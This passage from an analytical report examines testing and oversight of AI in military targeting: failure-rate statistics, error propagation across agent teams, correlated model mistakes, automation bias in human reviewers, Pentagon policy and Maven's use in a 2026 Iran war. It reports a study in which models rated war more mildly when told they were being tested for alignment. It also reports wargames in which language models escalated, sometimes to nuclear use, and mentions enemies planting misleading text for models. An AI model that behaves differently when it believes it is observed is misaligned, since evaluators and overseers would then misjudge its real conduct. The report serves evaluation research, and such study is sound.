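This rule also gave the bound for the carriers' arresting gear. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need 30,000 trials without a failure. If the model is replaced after a month, testers running 1,000 trials a day would finish on the day the replacement arrived. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 trials in total.

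A standard of one failure in 10,000 isn't very demanding either. A model that met it would fail ten times a day if each of Maven's 100,000 users asked one question a day.

A department of three million people has enough staff to judge the answers. If an expert takes five minutes per answer, 1,000 answers take 83 hours, or a day's work for about ten people. Judging that many answers for each of eight suppliers, with one model each, would take about 83 people one day. Finding 30,000 different realistic cases with known right answers is much harder.

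Testers can't get around this by repeating a few cases many times. Suppose they run 300 scenarios 100 times each. If *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between answers to the same scenario, the effective number of trials is roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 30,000 answers provide as much information as about 594 independent ones, which is enough to bound the failure rate only at about 1 in 200. Jensen and colleagues account for this correlation by using the scenario, rather than the individual answer, as their unit of analysis.

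*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends that organizations run their own tests on every update and automatically block any version that falls short. If testers give the old and new versions the same 30,000 prompts, they need to read only the cases where the answers differ. Repeatable output would reduce this reading further, because a model that disagrees with itself 7 percent of the time would produce about 2,100 differences even if nothing had changed. This comparison finds new errors but misses any that both versions share.

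### Test prompts and wartime prompts

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the test cases resemble the cases the model will meet in use. Suppose only 1 percent of the 30,000 test prompts look like combat. A model that passes every test has then passed only 300 combat prompts, so its failure rate on combat prompts could still be as high as 1 in 100. If a war starts and half of all prompts concern combat, the overall failure rate could reach about 1 in 200. That is 50 times the limit of 1 in 10,000 that the test seemed to establish, even though the model had not changed.

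Testers have good reasons to expect such a gap. They write clean prompts, while a tired analyst pastes in half a message and asks what it means. An enemy changes tactics and may plant text to mislead the model. Testers also often examine a model alone, although its behaviour depends on the system prompt, documents and tools around it. Jensen and colleagues therefore want each configured system tested separately.

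Telling a model that it is being tested can also change its answers. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to order a war. He varied five facts, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, in all 32 combinations, and asked about each combination ten times. He then repeated the questions with one sentence added: "You are tested for alignment with human values." The average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average went down.

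The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian victims had the largest influence on 12 when it was included. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support, and to a lesser extent because they gave more weight to civilian victims. A test that told the models they were being tested would therefore have measured milder judgments that also weighed the facts differently.

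Chupilkin cautions that this doesn't show deception. The sentence was also unusually blunt, and a real test might contain no such hint. But the shift makes models look safer in tests than in use, which is more dangerous than the opposite error. Testers could measure the shift by running the same cases with and without signs of a test. They could also narrow the wider gap between tests and use by drawing cases from questions that staff asked in exercises and operations. The White House has asked for plans for an AI test range for national security uses, if Congress provides the money.

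## Experiments on errors passing between models

Testing models one at a time can't show what happens when one model's output becomes another's input. In the waterworks example, a wrong label became dangerous only because several assistants built on each other's work. Researchers have studied such handoffs directly, though mostly in civilian tasks.

### What goes wrong in teams of agents

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) compiled a collection of traces that many later studies use. Each trace is a full record of what every agent wrote and did in a system where several language-model agents divide up a job, such as writing a program. The team identified 14 kinds of failure with six expert annotators, then used a language model to label 1,642 traces from seven systems. The model's labels matched the experts' 94 percent of the time in a validation test.

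| Type of failure | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | 44.2% | An agent repeats a step it has already finished |
| Coordination | 32.3% | An agent ignores what another agent has told it |
| Checking | 23.5% | A checker approves a chess program because it compiles |

The coordination figure is too high for our purposes because it includes 13.2 percentage points for agents whose actions contradict their own reasoning, which can also happen when a model works alone. Without those cases, about 19 percent of the failures were breakdowns between agents.

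The share also depends on how much the agents communicate. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied the same categories to more than 1,600 failed runs in a study of when a model should consult a stronger one. On a programming benchmark, coordination failures became common when the model did not choose when to ask for advice, mostly because it ignored the advice, so consulting a second model can introduce a new kind of failure. Coordination failures were rarer on a customer-service benchmark.

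These percentages are rough, because people disagree about what went wrong. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), experts who reviewed the same traces disagreed about whether some steps were faulty. *MASIF* (2026) used a model to search 1,828 traces for hidden failures. Two people who audited 45 of those traces found 21 failures that the model had missed. Only five of the 21 were on both people's lists, so there were probably more. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that faulty runs often finish without any error message, much as the waterworks file looked complete when it reached the officer.

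*EAIR* (2026), in which an auditing model reread 100 of Cemri's traces, describes the pattern closest to the waterworks case. One agent is unsure of a claim, the doubt gets lost at the handoff, and the next agent treats the claim as an established fact or even as independent confirmation. The paper illustrates its findings with five examples from five different systems. The problem is evidently not limited to one design, but five chosen examples don't show how often it occurs.

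### How often different models make the same mistake

Having eight AI vendors helps the Pentagon catch a model's mistakes only if the vendors' models make different ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models that answered about 14,000 questions with four options each, this happened 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if models picked randomly among the three wrong options. In a second set of answers, which covered 349 models and mostly had ten options per question, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

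Better models agreed on their mistakes more often. From the regression for the 71 models, we can predict the agreement between two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average:

0.602 + 0.055 + 0.054 + 0.026 ≈ 0.74

Being made by the same company added only about two points. The models an armed force would most want to buy are therefore the most likely to share mistakes, and buying from a second supplier helps less than one might hope.

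Random guessing is an unfair baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and some answers are marked wrong by mistake. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models picked the same answer and were marked wrong. Six of those questions were faulty or had a faulty answer key.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter baseline. For each pair among 38 models, they compared the pair's shared failures with how strongly the other 36 converged on wrong answers to the same question. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure averaged about 0.14 across ten benchmarks, a smaller effect than the raw agreement rates suggest.

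Tieman and Markou also found a possible way to choose models that fail separately. They measured how similar the models' writing was by using a compression program, which shortens two texts more when they share patterns. The score for shared failure was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers were not linked to less shared failure. Nobody has yet tested whether a team of models picked by writing similarity makes fewer mistakes.

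Shared mistakes matter most when one model checks another. A checking model that works out its own answer will reject a wrong one unless it has made the same mistake, and then its agreement looks like confirmation. Kim and colleagues showed this by using one model's answers as the key for marking other models. The judging model overrated less accurate models because it marked shared mistakes as correct, and it underrated more accurate ones because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A headquarters that used an older model to vet a newer one could therefore reject an improvement.

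The same study simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had chosen applicants independently, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 percent. Some of the agreement is reasonable, since some applicants are unsuitable. But if one model ranks a genuine warning too low for an analyst to read, all eight suppliers' models may also rank it low.

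### What happens to a planted error

Researchers trace an error through a system by planting it and checking for it in later outputs. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 false figures in a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. A researcher agent extracted numbers from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned them into prose, and a reviewer checked the report for consistency without seeing the filings.

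In one illustration, the researcher gives Boeing's costs as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst uses the false number to calculate an 8.3 percent rise, which the writer blames on supply chains. The reviewer praises the reasoning and has no grounds to object, because the report is internally consistent.

Without access to the filings, GPT-4o flagged 72 percent of the false figures just after the researchers planted them but only 51 percent in the final reports. A simple program that compared numbers with the source data caught 92 percent at first and 67 percent in the final reports. Most of the drop in detection came before the reviewer's turn, as raw figures became ratios and then sentences.

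Singh and Pawar then ran the chain on another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the checking program in different places.

| Where the program checked | False figures still in the final report |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 60.7% |
| After the last agent | 58.4% |
| After every agent | 16.2% |

The comparison makes early checking look more effective than it was. The check at the end could flag a false figure but not correct it, so it could hardly have lowered the number that survived. The program also had the right answers to compare with, which an intelligence staff seldom has. In about a third of the cases that early checks caught, the false figure disappeared but the correct one never replaced it.

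The repeated checks are also a measured example of common-cause failure. By themselves, the three checks missed 24.6, 48.3 and 89.3 percent of the false figures. If their misses had been independent, all three would have missed

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 10.6 percent

The three checks missed 23.1 percent of the errors. The first check had already caught nearly everything the later two caught, which is unsurprising because all three used the same program. A headquarters that runs the same checker at several points should expect similar results.

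The damage an error does can depend on where it enters the system. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They put a factual error either in the input that all the agents shared or in the input of just one. Across six ways of organizing the team, the shared error lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. The error given to one agent lowered it by about 2 to 4 points.

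Some of that gap is inevitable, because a shared error reaches more agents. But any headquarters whose models all read from one data layer, as Maven's do, is exposed to shared errors in the same way. Using the most capable of the three models gave little protection, as it still lost 21 to 33 points when the error was in the shared input. How the agents were organized mattered more in some cases. With one smaller model, accuracy fell from 38 to 8 percent when all the agents exchanged messages freely, but only from 34 to 28 percent when they worked in a limited number of feedback rounds.

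*From Spark to Fire* (2026) found that bluntly stated falsehoods mostly died out, while ones worded to suit an agent's role did far more damage. Corrections worked less well the later they came. An enemy planting text for a model to find would presumably word it carefully.

The scoring in such experiments can also mislead. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examined a study in which three agents planned a holiday and one had instructions to name the wrong destination. When a teammate reported the mistake, the scoring model counted the report as another mistake. Singh and Pawar's method of matching numbers has a similar weakness, because it would still count a false figure that an agent quoted to reject it.

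These experiments support the worry about using language models as an integration layer, although about 39 percent of the false figures disappeared in the chain with no checks. Conventional software that copied numbers from table to table would have passed on all of them. But it would also have left them unchanged and in the expected field, where a comparison with the source would find them.

### Automated forces on both sides

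The models discussed so far have been on the same side. In a conflict, each side's systems also react to the other's, and no designer controls the combined system.

The research organization RAND explored this with a wargame in which human players directed forces that included AI and autonomous weapons. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) report that players changed how much autonomy their systems had to signal resolve, and that the systems' speed led to unintended escalation. Deterrence has traditionally depended on people understanding other people, but here people also had to predict what machines would do, and the machines had to interpret people. The game helps identify possible failures, but it can't be used to estimate how likely they are, because people rather than working weapons software decided how the automated forces behaved.

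Language models later allowed software to make the choices in such games. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, all now obsolete, direct simulated nations. Their policy brief for Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports that all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. The most erratic model was the only one whose developers had not trained it on human feedback, which suggests that such training matters a good deal.

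Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used later models, though these too have since been replaced by newer ones. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear states in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players moved at the same time. Each announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw only descriptions of them, without numbers indicating their severity.

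The game occasionally replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident or an unauthorized act. Only that player knew about the replacement. The opponent saw an attack and had to guess whether it was deliberate.

No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, though the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. Strategic nuclear attacks occurred, but rarely. Conflict sped up when both sides had a record of doing what they announced. Deterrence theorists usually hope that such credibility will restrain an opponent.

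Results differed sharply between games with and without deadlines. Against its rivals, Claude won all six games without a deadline and two of the six with one. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Payne describes the two models as having nearly opposite strengths. A headquarters that tested either model only in unhurried exercises would have learned little about how it behaves under time pressure. However, there were few games, and those with deadlines also differed in other ways, such as what the crisis was about.

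The models' refusal to back down is harder to interpret. Every game ended with a winner, and one of the two national profiles described a leader who tolerated risk, so the models may have refused because they understood the game to call for it. Payne did not test human players in the same crises, but he cites a 2024 comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Even a model that only advised a leader could narrow the leader's choices if it never offered retreat as an option.

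*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that AI's effect on stability will depend fundamentally on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. On that view, a leader whose missiles would survive an attack has less reason to act in haste, whatever a model recommends.

### The 2010 flash crash

On 6 May 2010, fast automated systems with different owners interacted badly across the American stock market, and prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Rooney (2010) reports in *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* that federal regulators traced the fall to a large investor's selling program.

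The investor wanted to sell 75,000 E-Minis, contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at a rate equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Volume usually indicates how many buyers there are, but that day many of the buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and resell within moments.

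FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in one 14-second stretch those firms traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. They were mostly passing the same contracts among themselves. The selling program counted these trades as volume, so it could sell faster, which gave the firms more contracts to pass around.

A simple model shows when such a loop feeds itself. Suppose the program sells *S* contracts in one minute and each then changes hands *m* more times. Those contracts alone create a volume of (1 + *m*)*S*, so in the next minute the program sells at least

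0.09 × (1 + *m*) × *S*

When *m* exceeds about 10, this is more than *S*, and sales keep growing even if no new investor wants to sell. Below that level, the loop dies away. Neither firm's engineers could find the threshold by testing their own program, because *m* depends on everyone else's programs.

The fall spread because other traders bought the cheap contracts and sold the matching shares. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that about 8,000 shares and funds lost as much as 15 percent, and that some people in the industry doubted the regulators' explanation. Prices recovered after a five-second pause in the futures market.

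The crash is good evidence for Perrow's view of tight coupling, but it weakens the case against general-purpose models in particular. Every program involved was narrow, and the selling rule can be stated in one sentence. Readable software did not prevent the crash, because the danger came from how the programs reacted to each other. Two air-defence networks that each raised their alert level when the other became more active could form the same kind of loop without a language model in either.

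A language model might weaken such a loop by detecting that the enemy's activity is a response to one's own. It could also create new, unanticipated loops, since anything in the text it receives can affect its output, including the other side's public statements. In the market, prices could recover and regulators had a record of both sides' trades, advantages that a war lacks.

### The missing comparison with narrow software

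None of these experiments compares a general-purpose model with narrow software on the same military task. The tests using financial reports and Wikipedia questions have known answers and no enemy, and starting a war in a simulation has no real consequences. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) explains that a group of agents can fail in ways that its members don't fail alone. The flash crash showed that groups of narrow programs can also fail this way, so experiments would need to compare how often each kind of group does.

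Researchers could test Perrow's theory without waiting for a war by making two copies of a headquarters' eight systems, one connected by fixed links and the other through a language model. They could plant the same errors in both copies, such as a wrong label on a water tanker, then count the errors that reached the target file and the errors that people could trace back to their source. They would also need to plant contradictions that only a broad model could notice, or the test would be biased against the model.

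Such a test would need far fewer observations than a comparison of real accident rates, which would take roughly 235,000 real targeting decisions. With the same 80 percent chance of detecting the difference and 5 percent significance level as before, researchers could distinguish an error survival rate of 60 percent from one of 50 percent by planting fewer than 400 errors in each system. The test would measure how well each system contains an error once it is there, but researchers would have to count separately how often each system produces errors of its own.

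## Experiments on human review of machine advice

The experiments on teams of models did not include the officer who reads the final file and can reject it. Officials treat that officer as the main safeguard. President Trump told Time magazine in April 2026 that a human would always make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America (2026). If approval works as intended, it is a buffer that keeps the system loosely coupled, because nothing happens until a person agrees, however quickly the software finds targets.

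### What approval needs in order to be a buffer

A signature alone may provide neither time nor an independent check. Approval slows a system down and catches its errors only if five conditions hold, each of which made a difference in one of the earlier cases.

| Condition | A case where it mattered |
|---|---|
| Enough time to check | The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute |
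| Information independent of the machine | In 1979, officers compared NORAD's false alarm with separate satellites and radars |
| The skill to judge | Patriot training never covered the system's habit of misclassifying aircraft |
| The authority to refuse | Any sailor on an aircraft carrier can stop a landing |
| No penalty for delay | The Navy forced out the captain of the Stark for failing to defend his ship |

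Extra time for review doesn't make up for a lack of information. Captain Rogers of the Vincennes, for example, waited an extra minute and a half but learned nothing new.

### Early research on automation bias

Psychologists were already studying automation bias in the 1990s. They distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Requiring approval for every strike guards only against errors of commission, because when a model leaves a warning out of a summary, nobody is asked to review the omission.

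Experience does not reliably protect people against automation bias. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues found in 1998 that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. Among radiologists reading mammograms, however, the less experienced were more likely to follow an AI system's recommendation.

People can also trust narrow software too much. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how the British Post Office relied on a faulty accounting program, which led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 postmasters. Despite substantial evidence against the program, officials found it easier to believe that hundreds of postmasters were stealing.

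The skill to judge can fade as well. In 2009 ice on an Air France jet caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot switched off over the Atlantic. The crew then stalled the plane and didn't recognize the stall, despite the computer's warnings. Some analysts blamed the automation for leaving pilots with too little practice at flying by hand. Pfaff expects the same of staffs that hand their thinking to AI, and thinks they may lose cognitive skills they can't quickly regain when they need them.

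### Ten seconds to identify an aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries used advice on a simple military task. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft obscured.

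In each round, participants gave a first answer. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, and the instructions described it as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was randomly assigned to be right or wrong.

Reliance on the AI followed a curve resembling the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their knowledge. Few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

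Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. Their paper, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), compares the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who had attended university and were no older than 25. It uses only the easier rounds, in which the picture contained enough information to find the right answer. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the civilians.

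These figures understate the risk because they include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of switching to it was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes towards it.

This is encouraging evidence that future officers can resist bad advice, though it doesn't show that their training was the reason. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, three years after the civilians did, when AI was more familiar. The cadets also scored 77 percent in the practice rounds, against 52 percent for the civilians, and adjusting for this may not remove every difference in ability.

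Reviewing advice was also easier in the test than it would be in a headquarters. Participants gave their own answer before they received any advice, so they had a judgment to compare it with, whereas an officer who opens a finished target file sees the machine's answer first. Participants also had the evidence in front of them, while the officer in the waterworks example would have had to find the drone video.

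The cadets changed their answer in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two (11.7 and 11.4 percent). The adviser was wrong equally often under both descriptions, so the cadets gave it extra trust because of the label alone. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin regard this as well-calibrated trust, and outside the laboratory it usually would be. But if a supplier replaces a model every month and keeps the label "tested", officers could trust the new model too much when dealing with real targets.

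The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this figure is probably much too high. Only a changed answer counted as following advice, and judging by the number of trials, the researchers seem to have included those in which the AI merely agreed with the participant. Participants who were right from the start and kept their answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. Concern about rejecting correct advice is still reasonable, since an officer who dismisses a correct warning can cause as much harm as one who accepts a false one.

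### When the reviewer and the machine share evidence

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with professional radiologists. AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, but contextual information that the AI lacked did.

The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as statistically independent of their own information. The second mistake is similar to that of the analyst who counts one sighting three times. When a person and a program examine the same X-ray, a misleading shadow can fool both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate tests would be.

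An officer who checks the label "missile fuel truck" against the same blurred image the software used is in the radiologist's position. If the officer also knows that the town gets its water by tanker, the review adds information the software did not have. The radiology result suggests that a headquarters may gain more from giving reviewers such information than from giving them another prediction.

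### Fluent explanations

The adviser in the aircraft experiment classified each plane as friendly or enemy without giving reasons, whereas a language model can give a page of reasons. Probasco and colleagues worry that conversing with a system in ordinary language encourages operators to think of it as a human companion.

Explanations can help a reviewer or mislead one. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people question and verify the output themselves. Explanations that are simplistic or mentally demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

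Broader output takes longer to verify. To check a summary of forty reports for omissions, an officer has to read all forty, which would take 80 minutes at two minutes each. Reading the model's explanation takes perhaps one minute, so a busy officer will be tempted to read that instead. Reviewers are therefore less likely to have enough time to check a general-purpose model's output than a narrow classifier's, even if both make the same number of mistakes.

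Researchers could measure how fluent explanations affect approvals by giving officers the same target files, some of them wrong, in three versions: with no explanation, with a fluent explanation, or with links to the original records. If the fluent explanation increased approvals of right and wrong files equally, it would only be making officers more trusting, without helping them tell right files from wrong ones, which it would have to do to be useful.

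### How the Army and the Navy trained their crews

Different organizations can review the same kind of automation very differently. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, which have similar modes. Each can leave identification to the crew, identify contacts automatically, propose targets for a person to engage, or fire unless a person intervenes.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic firing the Patriot's default because crews have very little time to stop a ballistic missile. Training emphasized rote drills over judgment, and the system's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War added to the crews' trust in it. In some of the friendly-fire incidents of 2003, the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, but human approval did not work as a buffer because a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified aircraft.

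The Navy relied more on its sailors, several of whom helped identify each contact even when Aegis could do it automatically. A 1991 training manual warned that the identification equipment might be malfunctioning and told crews to send as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that did not reply. If time was short, however, they had to assume that the contact was an enemy, which left them no way to act on any doubts about the equipment.

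Both services have had disasters, and they faced different threats, so the comparison can't establish which approach is safer. Aegis did not identify aircraft, so the paper also goes too far in treating the Vincennes as a case of a crew ignoring a computer that had correctly identified a civilian aircraft.

### A thousand targets in a day

Suppose a headquarters has to review 1,000 targets in 24 hours. This is not far-fetched, because American forces attacked thousands of targets within a short period of the 2026 war with Iran. One reviewer who never slept would have

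24 × 60 × 60 / 1,000 ≈ 86 seconds per target

| Time per target | Reviewer-hours | People on 12-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 86 seconds | 24 | 2 |
| 10 minutes | 167 | 14 |
| 3 hours | 3,000 | 250 |

A reviewer can look at an image and read a short summary in 86 seconds. Ten minutes might be enough to open two or three original records, and three hours might be enough to read the forty reports and call someone who knows the area. If two people have to review each target separately, the staff time doubles.

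Even fourteen people would have almost no spare capacity. Seven working at once could review 42 targets an hour, and nearly 42 would arrive. Standard queueing formulas, which assume that arrivals and review times vary at random, give an eventual average wait of almost three hours with seven reviewers on duty and about six minutes with eight. With only seven, the growing backlog would give reviewers a reason to approve files faster.

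How much a review achieves depends on how many errors it stops. If the machine is wrong about a share *p* of targets and the reviewer catches a share *d* of those errors, the share of targets that are wrong and still get through is

*p*(1 − *d*)

If 5 percent of the 1,000 targets were wrong (*p*) and reviewers caught 80 percent of those errors (*d*), they would approve 10 wrong targets. The results for the West Point cadets can't be used to estimate *d*, because a cadet who first answered wrong and then got the same wrong answer from the AI missed an error but wasn't counted as misled.

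The value of *d* falls when the reviewer and the machine rely on the same source. Suppose a share *s* of the machine's errors come from faulty records that the reviewer also trusts, and the reviewer catches a share *a* of the rest. Then

*d* = *a*(1 − *s*)

A reviewer may catch 90 percent of the catchable errors. If shared records cause 10 percent of all errors, *d* is then 81 percent and about 10 wrong targets get through. If shared records cause 70 percent, *d* drops to 27 percent and about 37 get through, even though the reviewer is just as careful. Extra time helps only if the reviewer uses it to consult other records.

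A more accurate machine can also reduce *d*. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose an improved model halves its error rate from 4 to 2 percent, but its reviewer relaxes and catches 60 percent of errors instead of 80:

0.04 × 0.2 = 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008

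Either way, the headquarters approves eight wrong targets among the 1,000. These rates are invented, and the headquarters would be better off with the new model if attention dropped less.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The current version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, took effect on 25 January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, and data sources that the relevant staff can audit. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or ask the operator for more input.

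The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to approve most of them twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review if they have no autonomous mode. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that the semi-autonomous category roughly matches what scholars call a human in the loop. The directive therefore relies heavily on the person who approves each attack, but its policy section sets no minimum decision time or evidence threshold, so commanders could call a review appropriate whether they allow 86 seconds or three hours for it.

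Some flexibility makes sense because a ship under missile attack has seconds to respond, while a planned strike on a building can often wait. But the Pentagon could set a separate minimum for each kind of target. For a building, it might require ten minutes and two original records from different sensors. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the directive for reusing this language from the 2012 version and missing a chance to clarify it.

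The directive also may not cover many of the language models discussed here. It applies only to weapon systems, and software that drafts a target file for an officer arguably is not one. Where the directive does apply, AI must have "explicit, well-defined uses", which would be hard to establish for a general-purpose assistant. A draft of the House defence bill would fill part of the gap. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, it would require the Pentagon to write guidelines for AI that supports or recommends decisions about using force.

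Sources also disagree about how secure the existing rule is. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) states that the Pentagon's January AI memo "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, published a few months later, describes the requirement as already established in the directive. The Senate Armed Services Committee's June draft of the defence bill would write the requirement into law. This would address a warning in Small Wars Journal (2026) that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise a directive without Congress, but it would not make the term "appropriate" any more precise.

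### The September 2026 hearing

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, including representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, a scholar from the Carnegie Endowment and an ethicist from the University of Massachusetts. The evidence on human review supports their general point. Someone who approves a strike without time or independent information is responsible for the decision but has little control over it.

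The witness list included nobody from the Defense Department, which had made its own case that spring. In written testimony in May, Stanley described how Maven's engineers worked beside analysts to build tools that "amplify human judgment". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that AI gives the United States an advantage in targeting cycles. Stanley's argument is compatible with the witnesses' warning. An analyst who no longer has to search eight screens has more time to think about each target, unless headquarters uses the saved time to add targets.

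A low refusal rate could mean either good targets or careless reviewers. The Pentagon could find out which by mixing target files with known errors into its exercises and counting how many the reviewers reject. If reviewers catch around 80 percent of errors, about 60 planted ones would be enough to estimate *d*, the share they catch, to within ten percentage points at the 95 percent confidence level.

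## The record of deployed systems in the 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the total had reached 13,000 after one month. American commanders used the Maven Smart System to help choose targets, so the war provides the first large record of how people use such a system under pressure.

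Two mistakes from the war are publicly known in some detail: the near-boarding of a Chinese ship and a missile strike on a school in the town of Minab. Most of what is known about how they happened comes from anonymous officials, and the Pentagon has not published its investigation of the school strike.

### What Maven and Claude did

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. The language model inside Maven was Anthropic's Claude. Desmarais (2026) writes that the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract after the company refused to remove guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reports that Trump still launched the attack with the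 help of Anthropic's tools, within hours of declaring that the government would stop using them. Claude was evidently hard to replace overnight, and Perrow counts parts that are hard to substitute as a danger sign.

Public accounts don't separate Claude's work from the rest of Maven's, although proposing a target is very different from calculating its coordinates or storing its file. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that "the software" generated hundreds of strike coordinates. Dataconomy reports that Maven helped process 1,000 targets.

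Analysts had probably chosen many of the targets before the war. According to a former defense official in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, specialized analysts designate buildings as targets years in advance. Maven may therefore have mostly ranked an existing list on the first day. If so, the 1,000 targets are weaker evidence of what a language model can find, and old mistakes in the list passed straight into the new system.

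The pace dropped after the opening assault. If the first day accounted for 1,000 of the 13,000 targets, the average for the rest of the month was a little over 400 a day.

The models kept changing during the war. In August, an official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the Defense Department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. Testers running 1,000 trials a day would have finished 4,000 in that time. If they saw no failures, they could have concluded only that the model failed less than about once in 1,300 uses. The department may have had access before the release, which would have allowed more testing.

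### How the false report about the Chinese ship spread

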